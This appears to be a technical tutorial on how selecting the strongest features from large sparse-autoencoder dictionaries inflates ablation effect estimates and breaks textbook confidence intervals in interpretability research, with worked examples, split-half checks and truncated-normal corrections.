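# Confidence intervals for interpretability findings selected from large feature dictionaries

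## Feature effects, confidence intervals and the problem of selection

Mechanistic interpretability studies how the internal parts of a neural network produce its behaviour. In much of this work, researchers alter thousands of candidate parts one at a time and report the few that change the output most, with an estimate of the size of each effect. If they use the same data to select a part and to measure its effect, the estimate is too large on average and the textbook margin of error is too small.

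Suppose a researcher wants to know which parts of a language model help it answer questions about which languages people speak in different countries. The candidate parts are 16,384 "features", which a tool called a sparse autoencoder has extracted from one layer of the model. The researcher writes 400 prompts, switches off each feature in turn, and records how far the log-probability of the right answer falls on each prompt. She averages these falls for each feature, then reports the largest average with a 95% confidence interval from the usual formula. The interval would be sound if she had chosen the feature before looking at the data. Because she used the same data to choose the feature and compute the interval, intervals built this way contain the true effect less than 95% of the time, and in bad cases almost never.

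### Features, interventions and circuits

At every layer, and for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the prompt, a language model holds a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, its activations. The single numbers rarely have a readable meaning. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that researchers train to rewrite these vectors in terms that are easier to read. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write the result for an activation vector $x$ as

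$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i + b + \epsilon(x).$$

Each $v_i$ is a direction the SAE learned, $f_i(x)$ measures how strongly that direction is present, $b$ is a constant, and $\epsilon(x)$ is what the SAE does not capture, between 1% and 15% of the variance in their case. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises non-zero $f_i(x)$, so only a few of them are non-zero on any one token. A direction $v_i$ together with its activation $f_i(x)$ is called a feature (some papers say "latent"), and the set of all features is the SAE's dictionary. The example's dictionary of 16,384 features is a common size, but a small one. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released dictionaries of that size for every layer of two of Google's Gemma 2 models, along with a few of about a million features.

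Researchers find out what a feature does by intervening on it, for example by ablating (removing) it. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) does this by encoding the activation, setting the chosen coefficients to zero, decoding, and adding the original reconstruction error back in, so that the model loses only the chosen features. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) give a single-prompt example in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* Gemma-2-9B continues "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" with a probability of 0.349. Ablating one feature raises the probability to 0.403, a change of 0.14 nats in log-probability. (A nat is the unit of the natural logarithm; a gain of 0.1 nats multiplies a probability by about 1.1.) Ablating a different feature, which a search based on activations alone had ranked first, barely changes the probability.

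Steering adds a multiple of $v_i$ to the activations, whether or not the feature was active. It therefore measures what the direction can do to the output, whereas ablation measures what the feature was contributing. Activation patching replaces an activation with its value from another prompt. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an example in which the researcher saves activations while the model reads "The Louvre is in", inserts them while it reads "The Colosseum is in", and measures how far the answer moves from Rome towards Paris. Patching leaves unchanged whatever the two prompts share, such as being English sentences about landmarks.

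None of these measures a part's importance in an absolute sense. Other parts may compensate when one is missing. Heimersheim and Nanda mention a study in which backup components replaced about 70% of a lost contribution, so ablation showed only the remaining 30%. An effect size is the average change in a specified output under a specified alteration, and a different alteration can give a different number.

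Running every ablation for real is expensive. The example calls for 16,384 × 400, or about 6.6 million, separate runs of the model. Attribution patching replaces them with a gradient. If $m$ is the output score, $a$ the part's current activation and $a'$ the value that the intervention would put in its place, the estimate is

$$\hat\Delta = \nabla_a m \cdot (a' - a),$$

and one backward pass through the network supplies the gradients for all features at once. The approximation treats the rest of the network as a straight line, which it is not. An early test, in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), found only a weak correlation between these estimates and real patching effects ($R^2$ = 0.27). Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a share of the full range of effects,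 and got anything from 7% to 69% across fourteen pairs of model and task. One attention head in GPT-2 that ranked 7th by its real effect came 27th by its gradient score. For single SAE features the picture is better, at least as to direction: Guo and colleagues found that the gradient had the right sign in 91–97% of the ablations with any effect. Still, more prompts do not shrink this kind of error. An interval computed from gradient scores is an interval for the average gradient score, and the average effect of a real ablation may lie outside it however the researcher chose the feature.

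A circuit is a set of parts that together produce a behaviour, sometimes including the connections between them. Marks and colleagues build circuits by estimating the effect of every feature and keeping the features whose effects exceed a threshold. With the threshold at 0.1, their circuit for one form of subject–verb agreement in a small model had 86 nodes. Such a circuit is also the output of a search, and every effect that a researcher quotes from it has already passed the threshold.

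### The effect as an average over a population

The researcher in the example does not care about her 400 prompts as such. She wants to say something about a whole class of questions, of which the 400 are a sample. Write $m(x)$ for the log-probability of the right answer to prompt $x$, and $m(x \mid f_j = 0)$ for the same quantity with feature $j$ ablated. The effect of feature $j$ is then a population mean,

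$$\tau_j = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\,m(x) - m(x \mid f_j = 0)\,\big],$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution from which the prompts come. If the intervention varies as well, as in patching, where the researcher must also draw the second prompt, the average runs over both. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, puts a wide range of interpretability measurements into this form and insists that researchers declare both distributions. The choice matters. In one of Asiaee's experiments on a small image classifier, a pruned copy of the network agreed with the original in 99% of trials when each internal unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, and in 69% when the chance was 50%. Neither figure is the wrong one; they belong to different populations of interventions.

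The same holds for prompts. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) reports that prompts with different templates tend to activate different circuits for nominally the same task. An effect measured only on "In Turkey, people commonly speak" and other prompts with that template is therefore a result about that template, and a claim about the whole task would require sampling other templates.

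The uncertainty comes from the draw of prompts, since another 400 would have given a different average. The network itself gives the same output every time for a fixed prompt and a fixed intervention. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, computed the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 small on each prompt and found a standard deviation often close to half the mean. With gradient approximations, it often exceeded the mean. They add that circuit findings seldom come with any estimate of uncertainty.

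Three further things can change the number, and an interval computed from prompts reflects none of them properly.

The dictionary depends on chance because SAE training starts from random weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B from different random seeds and found that they shared only 30% of their features. Smaller dictionaries can be more consistent. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs of 16,384 features on GPT-2 and found that, on average, a feature from one SAE appeared in about 75% of the others. The features that almost never reappeared had little effect on the model's predictions, so their instability may matter less in a search for strong effects. But features with matching directions can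 still have different effects. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) compares the effect of ablating a feature with that of ablating its counterpart from another seed, in a model that processes images. Its standard is lenient, since a counterpart whose effect has the same direction but half the size just passes.

The intervention baseline is the value that replaces the feature's own, which can be zero, its average over a dataset, or its value on another prompt. On a task about comparing years, Méloux and colleagues changed the replacement from an average to a value from a corrupted prompt and changed nothing else. The circuit shrank from 28 connections to 16, all of them among the original 28. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) likewise found that the choice of output metric and corruption method could lead to different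 interpretability results.

The last source of error is the judge, a second language model that researchers use to grade replies when an effect has no direct numerical measure, such as whether steering has made a reply more formal. The judge can give the same reply different grades on different runs, and averaging repeated grades removes this variation. A consistent bias, such as one towards longer replies, remains in the measured effect however many prompts the researcher adds.

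When a researcher fixes the dictionary, the baseline and the scoring, the only remaining randomness comes from sampling the prompts, and an ordinary confidence interval measures only that.

### Standard errors, intervals and coverage

Suppose that the effect of ablating a feature varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 0.5 nats. An average over $n$ independent prompts varies less, by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$. Its standard deviation over repeated draws of the prompts is the standard error:

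$$\text{SE} = \frac{0.5}{\sqrt{400}} = 0.025 \text{ nats}.$$

A z-score is an estimate divided by its standard error. An estimated effect of 0.05 nats with a standard error of 0.025 nats has a z-score of 2, so it lies two standard errors above zero.

With enough prompts, the estimate follows a normal distribution around the true effect, so it falls within 1.96 standard errors of that effect 95% of the time. The textbook 95% confidence interval is therefore the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which here is ±0.049 nats. The 95% describes the procedure. If the whole study were repeated many times with new prompts, each repetition would yield its own interval, and the coverage is the share of those intervals that would contain the true effect. An interval is calibrated if its actual coverage equals its stated level.

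The formula assumes that prompts are independent and that the average effect is approximately normally distributed, and both assumptions deserve more scrutiny than they usually get. If 400 prompts are made by putting 20 countries into 20 near-identical templates, they carry less information than 400 independent draws. The normal approximation is doubtful because SAE features fire rarely. In the GPT-2 dictionaries of Gerasimov and colleagues, the reproducible features were active on 0.44% of tokens on average. At that rate, 400 prompts of 20 tokens would contain about 35 activations, and the average effect would depend on those few while most prompts contributed exactly zero. Prompts written for a task will activate the relevant features far more often than general text does, but the problem remains for the rest of the dictionary.

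### Why choosing by looking breaks the interval

Suppose the researcher searches all 16,384 features and, in the extreme case, none of them has any effect, so every true $\tau_j$ is zero. Each interval still contains zero 95% of the time, so about 819 intervals will exclude it by chance. The researcher picks the feature with the largest estimate, which is practically certain to be one of those 819. The 95% guarantee applies to a feature fixed in advance, over all draws of the prompts, and not to a feature chosen because it has the largest estimate in one particular draw.

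Selection also biases estimates when the dictionary contains real effects, but less severely. Each estimate is the true effect plus an error, and the features with the largest estimates tend to have both a large effect and an error that inflates it. Statisticians call this overestimate the winner's curse, and it grows with the number of candidates. Using one dataset both to choose a question and to answer it is called double dipping. Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, trace worries about it back to the 1940s. When they simulated picking the largest of many estimates, the ordinary 90% interval contained the selected candidate's true value in fewer than 1% of datasets when no candidate had a real effect, in 78% with effects of medium strength, and in 89% with strong ones.

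Selection distorts confidence intervals when effects are weak relative to the noise. A connection like those Méloux and colleagues measured exactly, with a standard deviation of half its mean, would have a z-score of 40 on 400 prompts. It would pass any sensible filter on every draw, so its interval would need no correction. The problem is with features whose effects are a few standard errors above zero, and a search through a large dictionary tends to find many of them.

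Interpretability researchers are aware of the issue. Asiaee warns that uncorrected intervals are "optimistic" when someone scans many components and reports the best. Guo and colleagues chose their features on 7,063 prompts and measured them on 1,755 others. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) picked ten features of GPT-2 that respond to particular names and ablated them on a held-out test set, which lowered the preferred name's logit (the raw score that the model turns into a probability) by 0.67 on average. A more common safeguard is a random control, as in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, which compares the chosen features with twenty random sets that are about equally active. This comparison shows whether the chosen features matter more than arbitrary ones, but it doesn't correct for the winner's curse if the measurement reuses the prompts from the search. The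 controls were picked at random, so their errors should not be biased upwards as those of the chosen features are.

### Selection rules and two kinds of coverage

A selection rule is a procedure for choosing features from the data, such as "take the feature with the largest estimate" or "take every feature with a z-score of at least 4". The selection event for a given choice is the set of all datasets on which the rule would make that choice. Under the first rule, the event for feature 7,301 consists of every possible draw of 400 prompts in which that feature has the largest of the 16,384 estimates. Under the second, it consists of every draw in which that feature's z-score is at least 4, regardless of the other features' z-scores.

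Once a rule is in play, "the share of intervals that contain the true effect" can mean two things. Let $S$ be the feature that the rule selects and $C_j$ the interval for feature $j$. Unconditional coverage counts over all repetitions of the study, and asks whether the interval contains the true effect of whichever feature won that time:

$$\Pr(\tau_S \in C_S).$$

Conditional coverage counts only the repetitions in which the same feature won:

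$$\Pr(\tau_j \in C_j \mid S = j).$$

If a rule can select several features at once, the condition is that $j$ is among them.

Neufeld and colleagues ran a simulation in which unconditional coverage differed from coverage conditional on which candidate was selected. One candidate had a true value of 4 and all the others had 0. Each estimate had a standard error of 1, and the candidate with the largest estimate was selected. Over 2,000 simulated datasets, the ordinary 90% interval had an unconditional coverage of 85.2%, about five percentage points below the nominal level. Coverage was 93.6% when the candidate with the real effect was selected and zero when any other candidate was selected.

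The interval for a candidate whose true value is 0 contains that value only if the estimate is below 1.645, and an estimate that low is hardly ever selected over a rival centred on 4. When the real effect's estimate is very low, a candidate with a true value of 0 tends to be selected instead, so the worst underestimates are not counted and the real effect's coverage is inflated. The two coverages together imply that the real effect was selected in about 91% of studies, which account for the high overall coverage. In the remaining 9%, the selected candidate had no effect and every interval missed the true value, which a researcher would not suspect from the overall figure of 85.2% alone.

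If an interval has 90% conditional coverage for every feature that the rule might select, its unconditional coverage is at least 90%, because unconditional coverage is a weighted average of the conditional coverages. The reverse does not hold, since an interval with 90% unconditional coverage can have lower conditional coverage for some features. Statisticians disagree about which kind of coverage to require.

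### A running example

In the opening case, suppose the standard deviation across prompts is 0.5 nats for every feature, so each estimate has a standard error of 0.025 nats. Suppose also that the researcher reports every feature whose ablation lowers the log-probability by at least 4 standard errors, or 0.10 nats, rather than only the strongest feature. This threshold is strict by ordinary standards, but even if no feature in the dictionary had any effect, a search of this size would still report one about half the time.

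Two features pass.

| Observed z-score | Estimated effect (nats) | Textbook 95% interval (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2 | 0.105 | 0.056 to 0.154 |
| 6.0 | 0.150 | 0.101 to 0.199 |

The reliability of these intervals depends on the true effects, which the researcher does not know. A feature with a true effect of 0.05 nats, or 2 standard errors, reaches the threshold in only about 2% of draws. When it does, its z-score is at least 4, so the lower end of its interval is at least 2.04 standard errors and the interval misses the true value of 2. Its conditional coverage is therefore zero. For a feature with a true effect of 6 standard errors, which passes in about 98% of draws, the same formula gives conditional coverage of 97%.

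Among the draws in which a feature passes, its z-score follows a normal distribution truncated below 4. The truncation matters more the closer the feature's z-score is to 4. The feature at 4.2 would have been left out of the report if its estimate had been slightly more than 0.005 nats lower, while the feature at 6.0 had ten times that margin.

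## How much searching a large dictionary inflates the reported effect

The overestimate is easiest to calculate when every feature has the same true effect $\tau$, because then only noise determines which estimate is largest. Let each of $m$ estimates be $\hat\tau_j = \tau + sZ_j$, where $s$ is the standard error and the $Z_j$ are independent standard normal draws. The reported effect is the largest estimate, which exceeds $\tau$ by $s$ times the largest of the $m$ draws.

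### The largest of many noisy estimates

For large $t$, the chance that a single draw exceeds $t$ is approximately

$$\Pr(Z > t) \approx \frac{e^{-t^2/2}}{t\sqrt{2\pi}}.$$

The largest of $m$ draws tends to lie near the point that about one draw in $m$ exceeds. Ignoring the denominator, that point satisfies $m\,e^{-t^2/2} = 1$, so $t = \sqrt{2\ln m}$, or 4.41 for a dictionary of 16,384. This is a little too high, because the denominator makes large draws rarer. A better approximation to the average maximum, with $\gamma \approx 0.577$ (Euler's constant), is

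$$\mathbb{E}\max_j Z_j \approx \sqrt{2\ln m} - \frac{\ln\ln m + \ln 4\pi - 2\gamma}{2\sqrt{2\ln m}},$$

which gives about 4.0. With the running example's standard error of 0.025 nats, the best of 16,384 equally useful features looks 0.10 nats better than it is. If none of them had any effect, the winner would still land, on average, about where the researcher put her threshold.

| Candidates | $\sqrt{2\ln m}$ | Average maximum (standard errors) | Overestimate with 400 prompts (nats) |
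|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.04 | 1.42 | 0.036 |
| 144 | 3.15 | 2.64 | 0.066 |
| 16,384 | 4.41 | 3.97 | 0.099 |
| 131,072 | 4.85 | 4.44 | 0.111 |
| 1,048,576 | 5.27 | 4.87 | 0.122 |

The bias grows very slowly with the size of the dictionary. Searching the first 144 candidates adds 2.6 standard errors, but going from 16,384 features to a million adds less than one. The short formula overestimates the bias for small searches. *Bag of Tricks or Bag of Myths?* (2026), on software that assesses suicide risk, applies it to the best of 8 candidate changes whose scores have a spread of about 0.007. The formula gives an inflation of 0.014, which the paper treats as an upper bound. The exact average for 8 independent candidates would be 0.010.

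A threshold inflates estimates even when the features don't compete. With the running example's threshold of 4 standard errors, the average of the truncated normal distribution exceeds a true effect of $\theta$ standard errors by

$$\frac{\varphi(4-\theta)}{1-\Phi(4-\theta)}$$

standard errors, where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal.

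| True effect (nats) | True effect (standard errors) | Chance of passing | Average reported effect when it passes (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.050 | 2 | 2% | 0.109 |
| 0.075 | 3 | 16% | 0.113 |
| 0.100 | 4 | 50% | 0.120 |
| 0.125 | 5 | 84% | 0.132 |
| 0.150 | 6 | 98% | 0.151 |

The true effects differ by a factor of three, but the average reported effects differ by less than a factor of 1.4. We can therefore infer little about a feature's true effect from a reported effect just above the threshold.

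### What makes the bias smaller

Using more prompts reduces the overestimate by shrinking the standard error. For the best of 16,384 features with equal true effects, the overestimate falls from 0.10 nats with 400 prompts to 0.05 with 1,600 and 0.02 with 10,000. The coverage of the textbook interval does not improve in this case, though, because the interval narrows at the same rate as the bias.

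When the true effects differ, extra prompts help more, since they also let the search tell good features from lucky ones. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), which studies systems that repeatedly adopt the best-scoring of several proposed changes, gives a formula for this case. For candidates measured on fresh data, the winner's measured effect exceeds its true effect on average by

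$$(1-h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_m.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the measured effects across candidates, $h^2$ is the share of their variance that comes from true differences, and $\kappa_m$ is the average maximum of $m$ standard normal draws. If the true effects have standard deviation $\omega$, the overestimate equals $\kappa_m s^2/\sqrt{s^2+\omega^2}$. If $\omega$ is 0.05 nats in the running example, the overestimate is 0.045 nats with 400 prompts and 0.012 nats with 1,600, so quadrupling the prompts removes nearly three quarters of the bias. The calculation assumes that true effects follow a normal distribution. Real dictionaries probably have many features with effects near zero and a few with effects far from it, so these figures are only a guide.

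A clear leader removes most of the bias from selecting the top-ranked feature. If one feature ranks first on every draw of the prompts, selecting it is no different from naming it in advance. *How much does your data exploration overfit?* (2015) bounds selection bias by how much information about the data the choice reveals. For a fixed rule applied to normal estimates with equal standard errors, the bias is at most $\sqrt{2H}$ standard errors, where $H$ is the entropy of the choice over repeated studies. If all $m$ features are equally likely to rank first, $H = \ln m$ and the bound is $\sqrt{2\ln m}$. If the same feature always ranks first, the bound is zero. If ten features are equally likely to rank first and no others ever do, the bound is 2.1 standard errors, or 0.054 nats, whether the dictionary holds sixteen thousand features or a million. *Post-Selection Inference via Algorithmic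 Stability* (Zrnic and Jordan, 2022) proves a related result for searches that add random noise to the estimates before choosing. For such a search to still pick the leader reliably, the interval needs less extra width when the gap between the two largest estimates is wider.

Correlated errors usually reduce the bias too. All features share the same 400 prompts, so a prompt on which the model is easily disturbed can push many estimates up together. If every pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, the common part moves all the features equally and cannot help one beat another, so the average maximum shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. A correlation of 0.5 would bring the 0.10 nats down to 0.07. The bound $\sqrt{2\ln m}$ holds for any pattern of correlation, because for every $\lambda > 0$

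$$e^{\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\max_j Z_j} \le \mathbb{E}\,e^{\lambda\max_j Z_j} \le \sum_{j=1}^m \mathbb{E}\,e^{\lambda Z_j} = m\,e^{\lambda^2/2},$$

and taking logarithms and setting $\lambda = \sqrt{2\ln m}$ gives the result without using independence.

Features that never fire on the prompts have an estimated effect of exactly zero, so they don't add to the inflation. If only 2,000 of the 16,384 features fire, the average maximum is about 3.4 standard errors. Features that fire on only a few prompts can increase the inflation, because one extreme prompt can give such a feature a far larger average effect than normal theory predicts, and ranking by raw effect favours these features.

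### Coverage of the uncorrected interval

In the simulation mentioned in the previous section, Neufeld and colleagues used only 100 candidates, each with a standard error of 1. Ninety-nine had a true value of 0, and the other had a true value of 0, 3.5 or 7. In each of 2,000 datasets, the researchers computed an ordinary 90% confidence interval for the candidate with the largest estimate.

| True value of the one real candidate | Coverage of the nominal 90% interval |
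|---|---|
| 0 (no signal) | 0.85% |
| 3.5 (medium) | 77.9% |
| 7 (strong) | 88.8% |

With no signal, the interval contains zero only if all 100 estimates are below 1.645. The probability of that is $0.95^{100}$, or 0.6%, and the simulation gave a similar result.

In the medium case, the real candidate is selected about 82% of the time. Its interval covers the true value in about 94% of those datasets, because it is never selected when its effect is most severely underestimated. When one of the other 99 candidates is selected, the interval almost always misses. Overall coverage is therefore about 0.82 × 0.94 = 0.77, close to the simulated figure.

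The strong candidate is almost always selected. Neufeld and colleagues point out that when selection is nearly certain, conditioning on it changes nothing, so the ordinary interval needs no correction. The simulated coverage of 88.8% is compatible with a true coverage of exactly 90%, given the random error in 2,000 datasets.

The more candidates there are, the stronger a signal must be to be selected reliably. When the medium candidate, with a true value of 3.5 (0.0875 nats in the running example), is among 16,384 candidates instead of 100, it is selected only about a third of the time, and coverage of the 90% interval drops from 78% to about 28%. A candidate with a true value of 7 (0.175 nats) would still be selected more than 99% of the time.

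### Evidence from interpretability research

Published feature effects are often small enough for this inflation to matter. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) ablated features one at a time in nine language models and averaged the effects of the top 50. The averages ranged from 0.016 nats per prediction in Gemma-2-2B to 0.110 in Qwen-2.5-7B, and six of the nine were below 0.06. With the noise in the running example, a search could not distinguish most effects of this size from chance. The published figures may contain little inflation, however, because averages over far more predictions have far smaller standard errors.

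A study could measure the inflation directly by reporting the same features' average effect on both the discovery prompts (the ones used for the search) and fresh prompts. The drop from the first to the second would be the shrinkage. None of the studies below reports both averages, so a table of shrinkage isn't possible, but several come close to reporting both.

In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) ablated each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads, which move information between tokens, on the task of completing a repeated four-word sequence. Huang chose the five heads with the largest effects on 100 prompts and measured them on another 100 held-out prompts, where their mean effect was 0.412 nats (95% interval 0.353 to 0.474). The ranking of all 144 heads hardly changed between the two sets of prompts (rank correlation 0.974). In the smaller DistilGPT2,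 the held-out effect was 0.586 nats and the rank correlation was 0.957. The paper doesn't report the effects on the first 100 prompts, but the released result files contain them for every head.

Huang's random draws of five heads imply a standard deviation of about 0.1 nats between heads. If the rank correlation stands in for $h^2$, the formula above gives an inflation of $0.026 \times 0.1 \times 2.6$, or less than 0.01 nats, for the best head in GPT-2. This estimate is rough because the true effects have a longer tail than the formula assumes. But the held-out mean is thirteen standard errors above zero, which also suggests that selection contributed little to the measured effect.

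Sampling noise was also the smaller problem in a study of vision-language models. In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, Kadir and Sonntag (2026) looked for the heads of Qwen3-VL-8B that attend to the part of an image a question is about. They showed the model strips of six pictures, scored each head by the attention it sent to the relevant picture, and kept the top 100, about 9% of all heads. They then split the 400 strips of each collection into random halves 200 times and repeated the ranking on each half. They also varied the scoring procedure one choice at a time, again comparing sets of heads found on 200 strips each.

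| What differs between the two rankings | Heads shared, of the top 100 |
|---|---|
| Only the random half of the strips | 96–99 |
| Image collection (comics or photographs) | median 84, range 78–91 |
| Query type ("What is happening in the N-th panel?" or "Find the truck") | median 55, range 35–79 |
| Attention source (the tokens whose attention counts) | median 49, range 36–79 |

More strips would have barely changed the agreement between different scoring choices. The halves agree so well, however, because the score is an average attention weight, which may be much less noisy than the effect of an ablation, and because a list of 100 is long enough for most of its members to be well above the cutoff. Shorter lists were less stable across collections. For one pair of settings that shared 85 of the top 100 heads, the overlap dipped to about a third for lists of three to eight heads, though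 the top head was the same. Kadir and Sonntag give no split-half figure for lists that short, so noise may account for some of the dip.

Reproducible selection does not guarantee a causal effect, either. The heads found from the last token of the prompt were as repeatable as the others, yet hiding the image from them barely changed Qwen3-VL-8B's answers. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) found the same with single neurons. A ranking by average activation was almost perfectly stable across sample sizes, but removing the lowest-ranked neurons severely degraded the model.

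SAE features have been less stable. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) split 15 variants of its inputs between selection and evaluation and compared the sets of features chosen from different splits. The Jaccard index, which is the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either, was 0.39 with three variants for selection and 0.65 with ten. For sets of equal size, that means sharing 56% and 79% of their features. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) ranked features by how well a written explanation predicts their activations, and reports that the top features from two draws of the data can overlap hardly more than they would by chance. The mean scores stayed stable, so checking only averages would have missed the problem.

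Some studies separate the search from the test but measure different things in each. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) used one dataset to find features of two Pythia language models that fire disproportionately before a particular next token, and another to ablate them. For 45% of the 405 features found, ablation damaged predictions of that token significantly more than other predictions, compared with 0.5% of equally active control features. The remaining 55% does not measure shrinkage, because those features' association with the token may have been real in both datasets without the model relying on it, or the ablation test may have been too weak to detect an effect.

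By contrast, *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) holds out 10,103 examples from model training and computes both the feature attributions and the ablation effects on those examples. This guards against overfitting in training, but any feature chosen by those attributions is still subject to the winner's curse, because an example that happens to favour a feature can raise both the feature's attribution and its measured effect.

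Defining the effect wrongly can inflate it far more than the winner's curse does in a search over thousands of prompts. Guo and colleagues selected features by the coefficients of a linear probe (a regression of the model's output on a feature's activation) and then steered with them on held-out prompts. The typical coefficient was more than a hundred times the real effect of a small steering step. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, removing the 2.3% of GPT-2 features most aligned with the main direction of the activations cut the average effect of the top 50 features from 0.097 to 0.013 nats.

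### Estimating the inflation by repeated split halves

The inflation measured for attention heads in one model is therefore a poor guide to the inflation for features in another, so a researcher has to measure it in her own search. She can do this without running the model again if she has saved the effect of every ablation on every prompt, a table of 16,384 ablations by 400 prompts.

1. Divide the prompts at random into halves A and B. Prompts that share a template or a source text go into the same half, because near-copies on both sides would hide the noise.
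2. Run the entire selection procedure on A, including any filtering or choice of threshold.
3. Average the effects of the selected features on A, average the effects of the same features on B, and subtract the second from the first.
4. Swap the halves, repeat with a few hundred random divisions, and average the differences.

The selection in each division doesn't use B, so B's estimates are free of the winner's curse, and the average difference between the halves estimates the inflation in a search over 200 prompts. The inflation is smaller in the search over all 400. In the normal model above, for a rule that takes the largest estimate, the inflation with 400 prompts is between 50% and 71% of the inflation with 200. The 71% applies when all true effects are equal. The halves would then differ by 0.14 nats, and 71% of that is the 0.10 derived earlier. Repeating the exercise with 100 prompts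 in A shows how fast the inflation falls as prompts are added.

A threshold set in standard errors requires a larger effect when there are fewer prompts. A z-score of 4 corresponds to an effect of 0.14 nats with 200 prompts and 0.10 nats with 400, so fewer features pass on half the prompts, and those that pass have stronger effects. Selecting the same number of top-ranked features from half A as the full search reported keeps the two groups comparable.

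The bias returns if a researcher keeps only the divisions in which A selects the reported feature, to estimate that feature's own inflation. The feature was reported because its average over all 400 prompts was high, and half of those prompts are in B. Its estimate on B is therefore also too high, which makes the difference between A and B too small. The procedure estimates the average inflation of a search, and subtracting that average from one feature's effect gives neither the right correction for that feature nor a confidence interval. The spread of the differences over several hundred divisions is not a standard error either, because every division reuses the same 400 prompts.

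The correlation $r$ between all features' effects on A and on B is also useful. The Spearman–Brown formula, $2r/(1+r)$, converts it to the reliability of the full set, which can serve as $h^2$ in the formula for the overestimate. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) uses this correction to separate noise from real differences in how irrelevant context changes a model's answers. Its half-sample correlation on one benchmark averaged 0.73, which corresponds to 0.84 for the full sample. However, a few very strong features can produce a high correlation even when those near the cut are unreliable, so the A-minus-B difference is worth computing separately for the weaker half of the selected list.

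Comparing random halves captures only the noise from drawing prompts. If A and B contain different templates or come from different collections, the difference will usually be larger because it also includes real changes in the effect between populations. For Kadir and Sonntag's heads, moving from random halves to different populations lowered the number of shared heads from 96–99 to 84.

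## Correcting for a threshold or a top rank with a conditional likelihood

The split-half comparison gives the average inflation across a whole search. A researcher who selected features by a threshold can correct the estimate for a single feature using only its z-score and the threshold. She replaces the normal distribution of the estimate with its distribution over only the prompt samples in which the feature passes the threshold.

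### Dividing by the chance of passing

Let $X$ be the z-score of a feature whose true effect is $\theta$ standard errors. Over repeated draws of the prompts, $X$ follows a normal distribution with mean $\theta$ and standard deviation 1. The rule reports the feature when $X \ge c$, which happens with probability $1-\Phi(c-\theta)$. Draws below $c$ never reach the report, so the density of a reported z-score is the part of the normal density above $c$, scaled up until its total is 1 again:

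$$f_c(x;\theta) = \frac{\varphi(x-\theta)}{1-\Phi(c-\theta)}, \qquad x \ge c.$$

This is the truncated normal distribution. If we fix $x$ at the observed z-score and let $\theta$ vary, the same expression is the conditional likelihood, which is the ordinary likelihood divided by the chance of passing.

The denominator can reverse a conclusion. At $x = 4.2$, the ordinary likelihood is about 6,800 times higher for a true effect of 4.2 than for no effect. With a threshold of $c = 4$, a feature with no effect passes about 3 times in 100,000, and a feature with an effect of 4.2 passes 58% of the time. Dividing each likelihood by the matching probability makes the conditional likelihood 2.7 times higher for no effect. This happens because a feature with no effect that passes nearly always lands just above 4, whereas a feature with an effect of 4.2 often lands well above it. At $x = 6.0$, the division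 does not reverse the conclusion, and the conditional likelihood still favours an effect of 6.0 over no effect by about 2,100 to 1.

### From the likelihood to an estimate and an interval

The conditional maximum-likelihood estimate is the $\theta$ at which $f_c(x;\theta)$ is highest. Setting the derivative of its logarithm to zero gives

$$x = \theta + \frac{\varphi(c-\theta)}{1-\Phi(c-\theta)}.$$

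The right-hand side is the average z-score of a feature with true effect $\theta$ when it passes, the same quantity that underlies the table of inflated averages in the previous section. The estimate is therefore the true effect whose inflated average equals the reported effect. For example, a reported effect of 0.120 nats gives an estimate of 0.100 nats.

This estimate is still biased. *Bayesian methods to overcome the winner's curse in genetic studies* (2009) proves that no estimator is unbiased conditional on passing a threshold, even when the standard error is known. An unbiased estimator would have to subtract from $x$ a correction whose average over the passing draws equals the inflation for every possible $\theta$. The only such correction is zero everywhere above $c$ and infinite at $c$, so no usable estimator can apply it.

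A researcher can instead ask for an estimate that is too high in half of the passing draws and too low in the other half. This median-unbiased estimate comes from the same calculation as the confidence interval, which Dzemski, Okui and Wang (2025), in *Location Characteristics of Conditional Selective Confidence Intervals via Polyhedral Methods*, set out for exactly this one-sided threshold. It uses the probability that a feature which has passed would score at least as high as the one observed:

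$$S(\theta) = \Pr(X \ge x \mid X \ge c) = \frac{1-\Phi(x-\theta)}{1-\Phi(c-\theta)}.$$

$S(\theta)$ increases continuously from 0 to 1 as $\theta$ increases, so any root-finding routine can find the one $\theta$ that gives a chosen value between them. The 95% interval runs from the $\theta$ at which $S(\theta) = 0.025$ to the $\theta$ at which $S(\theta) = 0.975$, and the median-unbiased estimate is the $\theta$ at which $S(\theta) = 0.5$.

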